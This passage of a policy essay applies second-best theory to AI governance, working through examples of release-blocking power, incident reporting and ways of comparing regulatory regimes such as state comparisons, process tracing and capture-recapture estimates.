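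A polluting monopoly, for example, keeps its price high by producing less than competing firms would, which also means less pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but cannot control the pollution, output and pollution rise, and people may end up worse off even though the economy is closer to the ideal of competition. Lipsey (2012) makes the general point in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on the context in which it occurs.

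*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Goodin. Someone's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer doesn't have one. The buyer may sensibly prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford has two of the three desired features and the Mercedes has none.

The same thing can happen with the capacities for governing AI. Suppose developers have ten models ready for release. Nine are safe and would each bring a benefit of 5, while one is dangerous and would cause harm of 20 or, in a worse case, 100. A country can leave the companies alone or let an official block releases. Suppose the official cannot tell which model is dangerous and blocks half of them at random.

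| | Average result if the harm is 20 | Average result if the harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No power to block | 25 | −55 |
| Power without information | 12.5 | −27.5 |
| Power with information | 45 | 45 |

When the harm is 20, giving the official power without information makes things worse, although giving her both is the best arrangement. When the harm is 100, even a badly informed official with power improves the result, and one who recognized how little she knew would do better still by blocking all ten models, for a result of 0. Whether a country should add authority therefore depends on how much its officials know, how they act when they know little, and how dangerous the models are. A designer can't learn these things from a table showing that the country lacks authority.

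There is reason to judge proposals as packages, because the value of one part can depend on another. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary might rely on audits and incident reports to decide when to suspend a model. If Congress removed the audits to win votes but kept the suspension power, the secretary might have too little information to use it well.

*The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that more knowledge doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, even when it is free. For example, a regulator that receives excellent data on biological risks and none on cyberattacks may move its best staff to biology just as the danger from cyberattacks grows.

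*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, published in the Cato Journal, dismisses the theory of the second best as suitable for blackboard demonstrations but unable to help with real public issues. The theory doesn't tell a reformer what to do, since it implies only that a step towards the ideal might be a mistake. But that is enough to show that we can't conclude a country should add a feature just because it lacks it.

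The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the more precise objection that, if the features on the list are valuable in themselves and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. Liberty and welfare may meet those conditions. Most of the six capacities do not, because capacities such as speed and authority are valuable only for what a government does with them. Restraint on the governor is perhaps the exception, since many people would want protection from arbitrary power even if it brought no other benefit.

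Wiens also cautions that the warning applies only under specific conditions, so a reformer can't use it to reject every partial improvement. In an earlier article, *Assessing ideal theories* (2016), he argued that the theory does not refute the general strategy of aiming at an ideal, but means that people who follow that strategy must do some causal analysis first.

People who advise governments have reached similar conclusions without the mathematics. The economist Dani Rodrik's *Second-best Institutions* (2008) urges reformers to reconsider copying best practice. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) compares the AI strategies of four leading countries, including France and Singapore, and advises the Netherlands to start from its own interests and strengths rather than simply copy any of them.

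Instead of copying another system, a designer can use what Wiens calls failure analysis, which starts with a failure and looks for its causes. For example, the warnings that OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face suggest a rule about who must be told of such warnings and who must stop the tests. A designer could write this rule without deciding whether the United States should become more like Europe.

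### Comparisons that could teach more

Countries contain smaller units that are alike in many ways. Lijphart cites a suggestion to compare cabinet and presidential government by studying Manitoba and North Dakota instead of Britain and the United States, because the two are alike in nearly everything else. For AI, one could compare neighbouring American states or German states. Sun and Chen report that 13 German states had their own AI strategy or agenda by 2025. Chinese provinces would allow a comparison of local administrations under the same ruling party.

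Comparing states works better for police forces, hospitals and employers than for frontier developers. A police department in Texas can follow different rules from one in California. But OpenAI will probably run one safety process for the whole country, so the stricter state's rules may affect what it does in the other state.

Researchers can also compare the same institution at two different times. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, and then received formal requests about the same incidents. Because the companies, the incidents and the regulator stayed the same, comparing the two sets of answers would show what legal force added. The test would be imperfect, because the companies were still investigating and would have learned more by the second request anyway.

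Tracing how a decision was made can separate explanations that fit the outcome equally well. OpenAI's September pause in training, for example, could be explained by its engineers' worry or by scrutiny from senators and European officials. If the engineers were responsible, internal messages should show them ordering or requesting the pause as soon as they discovered the fault. If outside pressure was responsible, the messages should show lawyers and public affairs staff involved before the decision, and the company should not have paused for similar faults that nobody outside knew about. A failure to pause for those secret faults would be especially revealing, since worried engineers would have no reason to treat them differently. However, researchers need the company's records, and the company has an interest in which ones they see.

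Comparing one function is often easier than comparing whole political systems. For incident reporting, researchers could compare how long developers in California, New York, the EU and eventually China take to discover an incident, how long they then take to report it, and what the authority does with the report. Measuring discovery and reporting times separately would keep anyone from blaming a reporting law for poor monitoring or crediting it with good monitoring.

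The hardest thing to measure is how many incidents nobody reports. One way to estimate it is the method biologists use to count fish in a lake, which is to catch fish twice and see how many turn up both times. Suppose companies officially report 40 incidents in a year, journalists and victims independently discover 20, and 10 are on both lists. The official system caught half of the incidents that others found, so the total is probably about 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80, which leaves about 30 on neither list. The estimate will be too low if journalists find most of their stories in the official reports, or if some kinds of incident are hard for everyone to detect. A designer would still learn more from it than from the number of reports alone.

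Finally, people who defend a tradition can say in advance what would count against it, because almost any result can be made to fit afterwards. Someone who believes in binding rules could predict now that, after New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will report incidents faster than they did in 2026, and that outsiders will discover a smaller share of them first. Someone who believes in voluntary commitments could predict that the law will make no difference. If the first person gives faster reporting an 80% chance and the second gives it 30%, and reporting does get faster, the odds should move by a factor of 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7, in favour of binding rules. One such result would leave plenty of room for disagreement, but both sides could also make predictions about the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 and the European AI Office's first formal decisions, since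 neither yet knows how those will turn out.
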